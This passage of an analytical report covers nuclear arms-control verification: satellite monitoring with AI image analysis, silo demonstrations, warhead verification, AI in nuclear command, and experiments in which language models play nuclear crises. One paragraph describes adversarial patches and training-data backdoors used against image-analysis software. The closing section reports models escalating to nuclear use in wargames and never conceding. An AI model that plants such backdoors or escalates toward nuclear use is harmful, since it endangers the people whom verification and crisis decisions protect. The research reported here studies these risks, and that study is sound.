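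A satellite-based agreement would produce useful training data, because each exposure would show a launcher of a declared type at a known place and time. But if every truck in the training images had a code on its roof, the software might learn to detect the code instead of the truck. It would then miss unmarked trucks, the kind a cheating country would have. The developers would need to include images of trucks without codes, or digitally remove the codes from some of the others.

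### Rare violations and frequent alarms

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in the search for hidden launchers, because violations are rarer. Suppose a program examines 10,000 image tiles a day, each covering a small piece of ground, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. It would produce ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. If one tile shows a real violation that year and the program flags it, only about one alarm in 3,650 is correct.

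Analysts could easily check ten alarms a day, but the greater danger is that they would believe some of the false ones. If they wrongly confirmed one in 100 false alarms, their government would have about 36 false accusations to consider each year, and at most one true one. Raising the program's alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the program would also miss more violations.

These odds are much better for violations that last. A silo field under construction appears in images for months, so analysts can take another look before anyone makes an accusation. Loading a missile is much quicker. Morić and Korda cite a Sandia National Laboratories estimate that crews needed about 12 hours to load a Russian SS-18 into its silo. If a satellite takes one usable image a day at a random hour, it has a 50 percent chance of catching a given loading. If a country loads ten silos on ten different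 days, the chance of catching at least one is 99.9 percent.

Real satellites, however, pass at predictable times, so a country could plan its loading around them. Morić and Korda therefore want the interval between images to be shorter than the time it takes to load a silo. This seems achievable, since the equipment is large enough to see without very sharp images. Support vehicles are visible at a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, and an open silo door at 1.2 to 2.5 metres. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems* (Morić, 2022) listed about 300 commercial satellite systems, optical and radar, that could resolve five metres or better in September 2021.

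Crews also use cranes and heavy vehicles for maintenance, so one image of a crane is weak evidence. Morić and Korda would look for an abnormal rate of such work over time. Suppose a missile base has about 40 maintenance operations a year, usually give or take six. Analysts could mistake ten extra operations for normal variation, but 50 extra would be clearly abnormal.

### Deceiving the satellites

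A country could hide a missile in a supposedly empty silo by placing a cover over the missile that looked like an empty shaft. It would know when to do this because it would have to know when to open the door. Giving it little notice would make the deception harder, as would requiring it to leave the door open for a day or two. Photographs from several angles could also reveal that the shaft was too shallow.

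Someone could also try to fool the software. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) examines threats to AI that analyzes satellite images. Earlier research includes patterned patches that hide objects from aerial detection software, and backdoors, which an attacker creates by tampering with the training data so that the software makes a chosen mistake later. A patch on a missile truck would have to work from many angles and in changing light, and one that fooled a camera might do nothing to a radar. A person looking at the photograph would probably still see a truck. But the software selects which images people look at, so analysts should also check a random sample of the images it did not flag.

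Korda lists fake or altered images among the dangers facing analysts outside government. Such images would be a bigger problem for countries without spy satellites, which would have to compare images of the same place bought from several companies. That comparison would be important if a government made its accusation in public.

A country might want hundreds of decoy trucks to protect its real launchers from attack, but the other side's software could count the decoys as violations. Morić and Korda's markings offer a partial solution, because the country could show its real, marked launchers at the base, then remove the markings and mix in decoys on patrol. But an extra truck in the forest would then not prove a violation, since the owner could say it was a decoy.

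### Whose software, and who settles a dispute

Each country would probably insist on using its own software. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), which describes a way to detect very small nuclear tests, notes that training the model is the only part of the method that the verifying side fully controls. A government is unlikely to give up that control by sharing a program with its rival.

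A shared program for recognizing launchers would give both sides the same alarms, but each side could study it in private and look for patterns that fool it. Joint development, which *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* suggests, is therefore safer for a camera than for this kind of program.

If the software is secret, its output can't serve as evidence, because the accused country can't examine how the software produced it. The accusing government would have to present the images, preferably commercial ones, with their dates and locations, and explain what its analysts thought they showed. It would not need to mention the software.

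Suppose an American program flags a crane beside a silo that Russia has declared empty. Analysts would first check the image and compare it with earlier ones. If they were still suspicious, the United States could ask Russia for an explanation and name that silo for the next opening. Seeing the open silo empty would probably settle the matter, unless Russia had had time to remove a missile. A Russian refusal would itself be evidence. Morić and Korda argue that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate or clarify is a better warning sign.

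Under SALT, these disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officers, diplomats, scientists and intelligence experts met twice a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*. That would be much too slow for a disputed silo, since a crew can remove a missile in a day. A new agreement would need to require the owner to reopen a disputed launcher within hours.

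Even then, nobody could force the two governments to agree. The CIA paper points out that SALT had no impartial judge with authority over both. Patton and Podvig add that the same facts can lead to an accusation or a quiet consultation, depending on the politics at the time.

### Proving restraint without a treaty

Patton and Podvig propose a method they call demonstrative verification, which needs no agreement between rivals. A state announces a limit on its own forces and publishes a procedure for proving that it complies. Their main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos.

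1. The state publishes a list of all 300 silos with their coordinates.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos, adds a long random number to each entry, and publishes a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the entry, but that nobody can practically turn back into the entry.
3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. This could be the University of Chile's random number service or a EuroMillions lottery draw. The state reveals both entries, and anyone can check that they match the published hashes.
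4. A further random choice picks one of those two silos, and the next day the state shows that it is empty.

The state could show that a silo is empty by leaving it open long enough for satellites to photograph it. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, so a silo left open to the weather for long is very unlikely to hold either, even if no camera can see to the bottom. The state could also livestream the opening and put a hand-painted pattern beside the silo, so that satellites could confirm the location over the following week. The same methods could address the problem of the unclear launch tubes in Morić and Korda's plan.

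China is the most interesting candidate for this approach. Patton and Podvig cite estimates that it has built about 350 new silos but loaded only around 30. If those estimates are right, China could reassure other countries that most of its silos are empty without joining talks or revealing which ones hold missiles.

However, a state could cheat the random draw by listing some empty silos twice. A state with 150 missiles in its 300 silos has only 150 empty ones to put on a list of 200. It could fill the list by entering 50 of them twice, with different random numbers so that the hashes also differ. Every silo it then had to open would be empty. Patton and Podvig guard against this by revealing two entries at a time, since the same silo might come up twice. They acknowledge that the chance of this is small, and in this example it is only about 0.25 percent per draw.

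The procedure lets the state issue a new list whenever it likes, so observers can't count on the revealed entries adding up over time. If the list never changed, they would have a better than 85 percent chance of finding a duplicate within ten years. The state could rule out duplicates by adding a cryptographic proof that all 200 entries name different silos.

Patton and Podvig also rely on the work cheating would require. They calculate that a state would need 100 loading and unloading operations every six months to keep 150 missiles in silos between demonstrations and remove 50 for each one. A state that used duplicate entries could avoid this by loading 50 extra missiles once and leaving them in place, so satellites would have to detect the original loading.

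The day's notice before each demonstration may also be too long. Patton and Podvig say a day is too short to remove a missile, but they estimate that removing the front section takes several hours and removing the rest takes several more, so a fast crew might manage it. However, the silo's name would already be public, so any government or company with a satellite overhead could watch the work.

### How large a violation, and how soon

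The table below compares the two schemes. The percentages are for the earlier example of 100 silos declared empty, with 10 to 30 random openings a year, and apply only if an opening reveals whether a silo is loaded. The other cells are rough judgements. Those for demonstrative verification are based on a cheating state that uses duplicate entries and changes its list often.

| Violation | Cooperative technical means | Demonstrative verification for silos |
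|---|---|---|
| A new field of dozens of silos | Very likely caught within months, during construction | The same, since satellites watch anyway |
| 50 missiles in silos declared empty | Almost certainly caught within a year | Likely caught during loading, but not by the draw |
| Ten missiles in silos declared empty | 67–98 percent within a year | Possibly caught during loading |
| Two missiles in silos declared empty | 19–51 percent within a year | Probably missed |
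| An extra missile submarine | Very likely caught before it enters service | Not covered |
| Ten extra missile trucks | Uncertain, and could take years | Not covered |

Missile trucks are the weakest part of Morić and Korda's plan. A satellite can count the trucks that a country shows at its bases, but a cheating country would keep the extra ones somewhere else. The best chance of detecting those is at the factory, since countries build launchers in a few known plants. Giving each truck its own code could also help, in a way that a symbol for its base would not. If the same code appeared at two distant bases within an hour, the country would have at least one more truck than it had declared.

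Morić and Korda acknowledge that satellites could not fully confirm the number of mobile launchers, but say this was equally difficult under New START. That seems too generous to their plan, because New START inspectors could read a missile's identifier up close and look inside buildings. They also say in one place that their measures could provide as much transparency as New START, and in another that the chance of detecting a violation would initially be lower. The lower estimate is more convincing for mobile launchers. For silos, 30 openings a year could catch more cheating than New START's ten visits to bases did.

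At New START's levels, a few missed trucks would not change much. Ten trucks with three warheads each would carry 30 warheads, or about 2 percent of the 1,550 limit. Under a limit of 300, the same trucks would carry 10 percent. An agreement that relied only on satellites would therefore be better suited to holding arsenals near their present size than to cutting them deeply.

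## Can warheads, and weapons outside the old treaty, be counted?

An accurate count of launchers does not show how many warheads they carry or how many more are in storage. New START limited the warheads on missiles, but these warheads made up less than a quarter of all US and Russian warheads in 2021, according to *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021).

A warhead in its re-entry vehicle is roughly the size of a person, much smaller than the truck that carries an ICBM, which is longer than a bus. Crews can move warheads by road and keep them in bunkers. The US classifies a warhead's total weight, its dimensions and the amounts of uranium and plutonium in it, and Acton and colleagues say Russia's rules appear to be similar. Inspectors therefore can't look at a bare warhead or take most of the measurements that would identify one. AI can sort satellite images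 faster, but the images can't show how many warheads are inside a bunker.

### What inspectors could see

Once inspectors under New START had picked a missile, the host either showed them its front section in the launcher or took the section off and drove it to another building. In the second case, inspectors could keep the transport vehicle and lifting equipment in sight so that nobody could remove a re-entry vehicle on the way. They then counted the bumps that the re-entry vehicles made under a cover.

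Nobody had to prove that the bumps were warheads. Only one warhead fits in a modern re-entry vehicle, and a country gains nothing by claiming that an empty vehicle is loaded, because the claim counts against its own limit. It could gain by passing off a warhead as a decoy, so inspectors could use a radiation detector to test any object declared non-nuclear. A real decoy gives off no neutrons, so testing one revealed no secrets.

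Since the inspections and data exchanges stopped, the United States has had no agreed way to find out whether a particular Russian missile carries one warhead or three.

### Counting by load or by capacity

Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can carry three warheads each, but it loads only one on each. A rule that counts the warheads actually loaded, like New START's, gives a total of 100, while a rule based on capacity gives 300. The difference of 200 is the upload risk, the number of warheads the country could add without building more missiles. If it has only 120 suitable warheads in storage, it can add only those until it makes more.

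Counting the warheads loaded on each missile requires inspections. A capacity rule requires only a count of launchers and an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile, so Morić and Korda suggest one for an agreement without inspectors. The drawback is that a country whose missiles each count as three warheads has less reason to load only one, even though single-warhead missiles in silos make a first strike less attractive.

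Counting every launcher at full capacity would also put the United States over the old ceiling of 1,550 warheads. In 2022 it had 220 loaded submarine missiles, each able to carry eight warheads, so these would count as 1,760 before adding any ICBMs or bombers. Negotiators would have to raise the ceiling or cut launchers.

Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, used estimates from the Federation of American Scientists to calculate how many more warheads each country could deploy from its existing stockpile. Her figures include weapons stored at bomber bases, so they exceed New START's limit of 1,550 without implying a violation.

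| Force | US, deployed | US, fully loaded | Russia, deployed | Russia, fully loaded | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | 200 | 586 | Weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 1,920 | 640 | 992 | Months |
| ICBMs | 400 | 800 | 878 | 1,254 | Years |
| Total | 1,670 | 3,500 | 1,718 | 2,832 | |

The United States could add about 1,830 warheads and Russia about 1,110, which would raise the combined total by 87 percent.

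Bombers are the fastest to load and probably the hardest to monitor. The United States could truck hundreds of weapons from a storage complex in New Mexico to its bomber bases within weeks, and New START's rule for bombers would have allowed this. Adding warheads to ICBMs is more dangerous, for the reasons that led negotiators to ban multiple-warhead ICBMs in START II, but it takes years of work at the silos. Software that tracks the rate of this work could help detect a large upload to ICBMs, but it would help much less with bombers.

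These estimates are uncertain, especially for Russia. Knox notes that some analysts think Russia could upload thousands more warheads than her table shows. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for strategic forces, which is more than 200 below Knox's strategic figure. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think Russia's total is closer to 4,400. AI can't do much to settle these differences, because most of the uncertainty is about warheads in storage.

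Each country has worried about the other's upload potential. In 2009 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said the coming treaty should also cover warheads "in warehouses". The United States had many more strategic warheads in storage than Russia did. More recently, American experts have worried about Russia's reserves. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the end of New START on Washington's readiness to use its capacity to exceed the limits, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian state media report. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argued in October that the Trump administration would be right to upload.

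### Showing re-entry vehicles to a satellite

Morić and Korda propose counting re-entry vehicles from orbit. The inspecting country would choose a missile and a time, the crew would uncover the missile's front section, and a satellite would photograph it. A re-entry vehicle is about half a metre wide at its base, so it would span about five pixels in an image with 10-centimetre resolution and fewer than two at 30 centimetres. Images from the best government satellites would probably be sharp enough to count the vehicles, but images from most commercial ones would not.

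If the photograph shows three re-entry vehicles, the missile carries at most three warheads, but some or all of the vehicles could be decoys. This is usually good enough for checking a ceiling, since a treaty can count every re-entry vehicle as a warhead. But a country that used many decoys would object. If each of the 100 missiles in the earlier example carried one warhead and two full-size decoys, the count from satellite images would be 300 warheads, whereas inspectors with radiation detectors could have confirmed that 200 of those were decoys.

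Other countries' satellites could photograph the missile too. Morić and Korda propose keeping the time and place secret, and argue that a camera hundreds of kilometres away couldn't measure a re-entry vehicle's dimensions. Their claim seems slightly too strong, because a sharp image would give a rough size. But the US government has already published much clearer photographs of its re-entry vehicles with technicians beside them.

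The bigger weakness is the delay between choosing the missile and photographing it. New START inspectors could watch the front section throughout, but a satellite has it in view only briefly. With several hours' notice, a crew might be able to remove extra re-entry vehicles first. Software could help by flagging a crane that appeared at the silo after the notice went out. It would barely improve the count, since a person can easily count three objects in a photograph.

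### Proving that a warhead is real

Decoys become a serious problem when a treaty requires countries to destroy warheads. Suppose a country with 1,000 warheads agrees to cut to 800. It could send 200 fakes to the dismantlement plant and hide 200 real warheads. It would then declare 800 warheads but still have 1,000. Inspectors would need proof that each object was a warhead before the plant took it apart.

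Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off neutrons and gamma rays that radiation detectors can identify, but a detailed measurement could also reveal a warhead's design. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to limit what inspectors learn. An attribute check tests whether a few measurements, such as the amount of plutonium, fall within agreed ranges. Narrow ranges give away design details, while wide ranges could let other radioactive material pass the test. With template matching, inspectors need to know only whether the object matches a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile.

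Either check can use an information barrier, which is equipment that takes the sensitive measurement but shows the inspector only a red or green light. The warhead's owner has to trust that the equipment isn't secretly recording the design, and the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it to show green. A modern chip has millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small to check by X-ray. Some researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger and simpler.

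Zero-knowledge methods are meant to prove that an object is a warhead without revealing anything else about it. Suppose a golden copy, a warhead already accepted as real, contains 5 units of a material, and its owner puts it behind a screen containing 3. The inspector measures a total of 8 but doesn't know how much is in the screen, so the warhead could contain any amount up to 8. If a second object behind the same screen also gives 8, the two contain the same amount. A real test would also have to compare the objects' shapes and other materials, or a fake with the right amount of one material could pass.

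### The neutron-beam proposal

In May 2026 a team from MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a device that combines a template, a screen and an unusually simple information barrier. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built the circuit and tested it on uranium plates. The method works as follows:

1. A generator produces short pulses of neutrons, and a block of plastic slows them down. They travel through the object to a detector about two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive first, so the arrival time gives their energy.
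2. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium weapon, does so at 8.8 electronvolts. Neutrons of that energy arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse.
3. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds, and again between 95 and 105 microseconds, where the uranium has no such absorption. The second count guards against a fake that simply blocks neutrons of every energy.
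4. Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 increases. The inspectors compare the object's ratio with the golden copy's.
5. The owner puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam for both measurements. It acts as the screen, so the inspectors can't work out how much uranium-235 is in the warhead.

The circuit has no software or digital chips. It consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or test, and displays the counts on a row of lights. The detector's raw signal, which could contain secrets, reaches only 15 of the parts.

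In the test, a thin plate of highly enriched uranium stood in for the genuine warhead and gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. A plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, stood in for the fake and gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The difference is about six times the combined uncertainty and would occur by chance only about once in a billion tries. Measurements of the enriched plate on two days agreed closely.

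This is good evidence that the circuit works, but the fake was easy to catch. A plate with an enrichment level between the two would take longer to distinguish from the real one. The team had no plutonium to test, although it expects the method to work with different time windows. It also hasn't tested this circuit on objects with a warhead's complicated shape, or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron generator's output varied by more than 15 percent during one day, and the main result uses only the two days when it was stable.

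The countries would also need to trust the rest of the equipment, including the detector and its power supply. The inspecting country could bring several identical copies and let the host take apart all but two. If the inspecting country had tampered with two of ten copies, the chance that both would escape the check would be about 2 percent. Kowitt and colleagues call their device a proof of concept and leave the full procedure for certifying the equipment to later work.

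AI might recognize a warhead from a complicated signal better than a test based on a simple ratio. Kowitt and colleagues cite a study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with a zero-knowledge method. But neither country could check a neural network part by part, as it could check this circuit. AI would probably be more useful before an inspection, such as for simulating possible fakes, than inside the equipment.

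No treaty has yet used any of these methods to confirm that an object is a warhead. Acton and colleagues thought in 2021 that the technology was far from ready and that Russia and the United States would first have to do joint research, which was not politically feasible. Even access to the buildings has been hard to negotiate. From 1998 to 2003 the two governments discussed letting Americans visit Russian warhead storage sites to help improve security there, but the Americans never got past the fence. The Soviet Union had been more open in 1989, when it let independent experts measure the radiation from a cruise missile's warhead.

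### Warheads in storage

Inspectors could check a limit on total warheads without testing every one in storage. Acton and colleagues suggest putting a serial number on each storage container and letting inspectors count the containers in some of the rooms at a site. As with re-entry vehicles, a country gains nothing by claiming that an empty container is full, unless it later gets credit for dismantling the contents. The United States supplied Russia with large containers that can hold several smaller ones, so inspectors would have to be able to open some of the large ones and count what was inside.

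Brotz and colleagues propose attaching an electronic tag to each warhead that reports where it is and whether anyone has broken its seal. Inspectors would check that every warhead is genuine at the start. Crews could later break a seal for maintenance, but inspectors would then have to check that warhead again. Mayhew and colleagues describe schemes that skip the initial check and track every object a country declares to be a warhead. Countries might accept these schemes more readily, but the schemes wouldn't detect a fake warhead.

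Tags on thousands of warheads would produce a great deal of data, and AI software could quickly find a container whose movements were inconsistent. But a rival could use similar software to study the same data for weaknesses, so Brotz and colleagues suggest removing some of it before sharing the rest.

Without regular inspections, satellites could monitor access roads. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them. A truck would disturb the sand or chains, and radar satellites could detect the change on their next pass. Concrete blocks in front of bunker doors would force crews to bring in heavy equipment, which is easy to see. AI would help because software could compare every radar image of every site and alert analysts to unusual traffic.

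Satellite monitoring would still detect trucks, not warheads, and guards and repair crews use the same roads. Small transfers would also be easy to miss. Suppose a convoy carries ten warheads, and satellites have a 5 percent chance of identifying any one convoy. A country that moved 400 warheads in 40 convoys would have an 87 percent chance of being caught at least once. If it moved only ten warheads, the chance would be 5 percent.

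A country could also keep warheads at a secret site. Acton and colleagues think satellites and other sensors would probably be enough to detect this. A secret stockpile would need hundreds of warheads to matter militarily, they argue, and the guards and equipment for that many would be hard to hide. This argument is reasonable while each country has thousands of warheads, but it would be weaker after deep cuts.

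### Shorter-range and dual-capable weapons

The United States has about 200 non-strategic warheads. Knox estimates that Russia has 1,477, while figures from US Strategic Command imply about 2,000. The two figures for Russia differ by more than twice the American non-strategic arsenal. Russia says it keeps these warheads in central storage, away from the weapons that would deliver them, but outsiders can't check this, and many regional storage sites are close to the bases they would supply. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a storage site in Belarus appears nearly finished.

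A limit on non-strategic warheads alone would be very hard to check, because inspectors can't look inside the containers to tell these warheads from strategic ones. Many American experts therefore favor a single limit on all warheads. It would have to include retired warheads too, since they look the same and the two countries don't store them separately. This could cause a dispute over fairness, because Russia replaces its warheads more often and is therefore likely to have more waiting for dismantlement. An equal limit would then leave Russia with fewer usable warheads.

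In late 2020, the United States and Russia agreed in principle to freeze their total number of warheads for a year. The deal failed largely because Russia refused verification. The United States reportedly wanted monitors at the gates of the plants that assemble and dismantle warheads. Acton and colleagues doubt that scanners at the gates could have confirmed that a truck held real warheads without revealing their design.

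Many of the missiles and aircraft that carry non-strategic warheads are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Russia's Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry several warheads, is an example. Russia has fired the conventional version at Ukraine and deployed the missile to Belarus. AI can help recognize an Oreshnik launcher in a satellite image, but it doesn't help determine whether the missile inside carries nuclear or conventional warheads.

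A treaty could avoid the problem by counting launchers regardless of what they carry. Acton and colleagues propose an equal limit for the United States, Russia and China that would cover bombers, submarine missile tubes and launchers for ground-based missiles with a range of more than 475 kilometres. No country would have to disclose anything about its warheads. But the limit would also restrict conventional missiles, which all three countries want for other wars. AI would help check this limit, though launchers on trucks would still be harder to count than silos.

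### Russia's new weapons

Some of Russia's new weapons would fit the old counting rules. The Sarmat is a large ICBM launched from a silo, and the Avangard is a glider that flies to its target after an ICBM carries it into space. Inspectors could count their launchers like any others. The Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed.

The Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is harder to fit in. Russia said it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours during a test in October 2025. It can reach the United States, but it isn't a ballistic missile or a bomber, so New START's ceilings didn't apply to it. A new treaty could define it as a strategic weapon and count one warhead for each missile. Kristensen and Korda think it is probably several years from deployment, which leaves time to agree on a definition. AI might help find its launch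 sites, but it doesn't help with the main problem of getting Russia to include the weapon.

### China's forces

Whether China looks ahead of or behind Russia and the United States depends on whether a treaty counts launchers or warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more ICBM launchers than either country. But it had only about 620 warheads, compared with about 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the US stockpile at about 3,700. China was proportionally even further behind in deployed warheads. It may have had up to 34, while Russia and the United States had roughly 1,700 each.

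China therefore has little reason to accept an equal limit on all warheads near its present number, since this would stop its build-up. The United States and Russia would also refuse, because they would have to make enormous cuts. A limit on launchers would affect the three countries more equally, but many Chinese launchers may be empty. The Pentagon estimated in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. This is well above the roughly 30 that Patton and Podvig used for their proposal, but most of the silos would still be empty.

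Even a silo that holds a missile may not contain a warhead, because China has traditionally stored its warheads separately from its missiles. A rule that attributed one warhead to every silo would count hundreds that aren't there. But it would limit how many warheads China could later add to its missiles, and China might accept the overcount if it preferred not to reveal which silos held missiles. AI helps outsiders find China's silos and watch crews load missiles into them, but it is much less help in locating the 620 warheads.

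## Does AI decision support make numerical limits matter less?

A treaty could produce an accurate count of every warhead without affecting how governments decide to use them. Software could affect that decision at four stages between a sensor reading and a launch order.

| Stage | What software could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out missiles among the objects that satellites and radars detect | It reports a missile that doesn't exist |
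| Assessment | Combine sensor data with intelligence to estimate whether an attack is under way | It mistakes a test launch for an attack |
| Option planning | Match weapons to targets and draft plans for a leader to choose from | It leaves out a more restrained plan |
| Transmission | Keep messages moving over damaged networks and detect intruders | It blocks a real order or misses a forged one |

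### What governments say they use

Most of what the United States has disclosed is about warning and assessment. As Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. Both are development projects, so they don't show what warning crews use today.

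Commanders have described their use of AI only in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The current head said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Neither said which of the more than 250 systems in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) contain AI.

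Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other uses of AI, although work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more worried, arguing in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is entering nuclear systems before governments have safeguards in place. Both could be right, since even a low-priority project can go ahead without a proper safety review.

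There is much less public evidence about option planning. The United States used AI to help plan operations in its 2026 war with Iran, but that was a conventional war. Claims that software already drafts nuclear options for a president are speculation.

The best-known case of automation in nuclear command is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built decades ago and Russia reportedly still maintains. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it lost contact with the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level official. It follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. This could refer to a machine or to standing orders for its officers.

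Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Herbert Lin of Stanford University points out that such promises often leave it unclear whether humans must also assess the warnings behind the decision.

### How faster targeting shortens the time to decide

AI could reduce how long a leader can safely wait before deciding whether to launch, even though it doesn't make missiles fly faster. A country with second-strike capability can find out what happened and respond hours or days after an attack. If a rival can find its missiles and assign weapons to them within minutes, the country may have to fire before the attack lands.

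Suppose a land-based missile will arrive in 30 minutes. If detecting and confirming the launch takes five minutes, and sending an order and firing in return takes another ten, a leader has 15 minutes to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in ten minutes, which would leave no time to decide.

A government in this position could plan to launch on warning, after its sensors report an attack but before the warheads arrive. It could also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or automate the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to tempt governments that fear an attack could kill their leaders. They also say AI could speed up conventional war too, so a government might fear losing its leaders or its army before it could react.

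None of these choices would violate a limit on warheads. New START counted a missile the same way whether its crew could fire it within minutes or needed days to prepare, and it had no rules on who could order a launch.

This argument is weaker for a country that trusts its submarines to stay hidden. Missile silos have also created pressure to launch on warning for decades, so AI is not the only source of it. AI would add most to that pressure in countries that rely on truck-mounted missiles and have few or no submarines at sea.

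Automation could also appeal to a government that wants to make threats. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that humans controlled the launch, and others read that it would happen automatically. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and made the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down. But the politicians didn't find the automated threat more believable on average, and their answers may not predict what they would do in a real crisis.

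### Could better warning buy time?

AI could also give leaders more time. In the 30-minute example, software that confirmed a launch in one minute instead of five would leave 19 minutes to decide.

Agahi describes several ways AI could also reduce false alarms. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, check it against other sensors, and look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Detecting faulty sensors would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz note that humans caught the errors in past cases that could have led to mistaken retaliation.

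Detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which Agahi argues takes political and military context that software may lack. In satellite data, a single missile fired during a scheduled exercise could look identical to the same missile fired during a war.

More accurate software could even increase the danger if people trusted it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every five years, and its crew rejects 99 out of 100. The crew would accept a false alarm about once in 500 years. If new software halves the number of false alarms, but the crew comes to trust it and rejects only 95 out of 100, it would accept one about once in 200 years, or two and a half times as often.

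An enemy could also try to fool the software. The Modern War Institute warns that false signals or corrupted data could have cascading effects on AI in nuclear command. It favors human override mechanisms and policies that deliberately slow decisions.

Better warning therefore may not give a government more time to decide, because the government could use the minutes saved either to check the evidence or to respond sooner. Cotton's stated aim of accelerating decisions could mean either.

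### When language models play nuclear crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help staff summarize a crisis or draft options. Most experiments have instead tested how the models act when playing a national leader or advising one.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used non-strategic nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

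All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulated games, but a model chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

Models chose nuclear use much less often when researchers asked them single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose to use them in less than 2 percent.

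Part of the difference is that Payne's games gave the models many chances to escalate. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. Even a constant 2 percent chance of nuclear use per decision would lead to at least one use in nearly half of such games. The rest of the difference may come from the models reacting to each other and from higher-pressure scenarios.

Jensen and colleagues also asked models whether a country should cooperate with an arms control agreement, and the only choices were to cooperate or not. Two of the models, GLM and Gemini, chose not to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. The high refusal rates may partly reflect the lack of a middle option.

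### Small changes, different answers

The models often gave different answers to the same question. In the benchmark, all five answers to a crisis question matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), though some of this difference could reflect the two countries' real policies.

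Deadlines had a large effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may not stay restrained in a crisis, when time is short.

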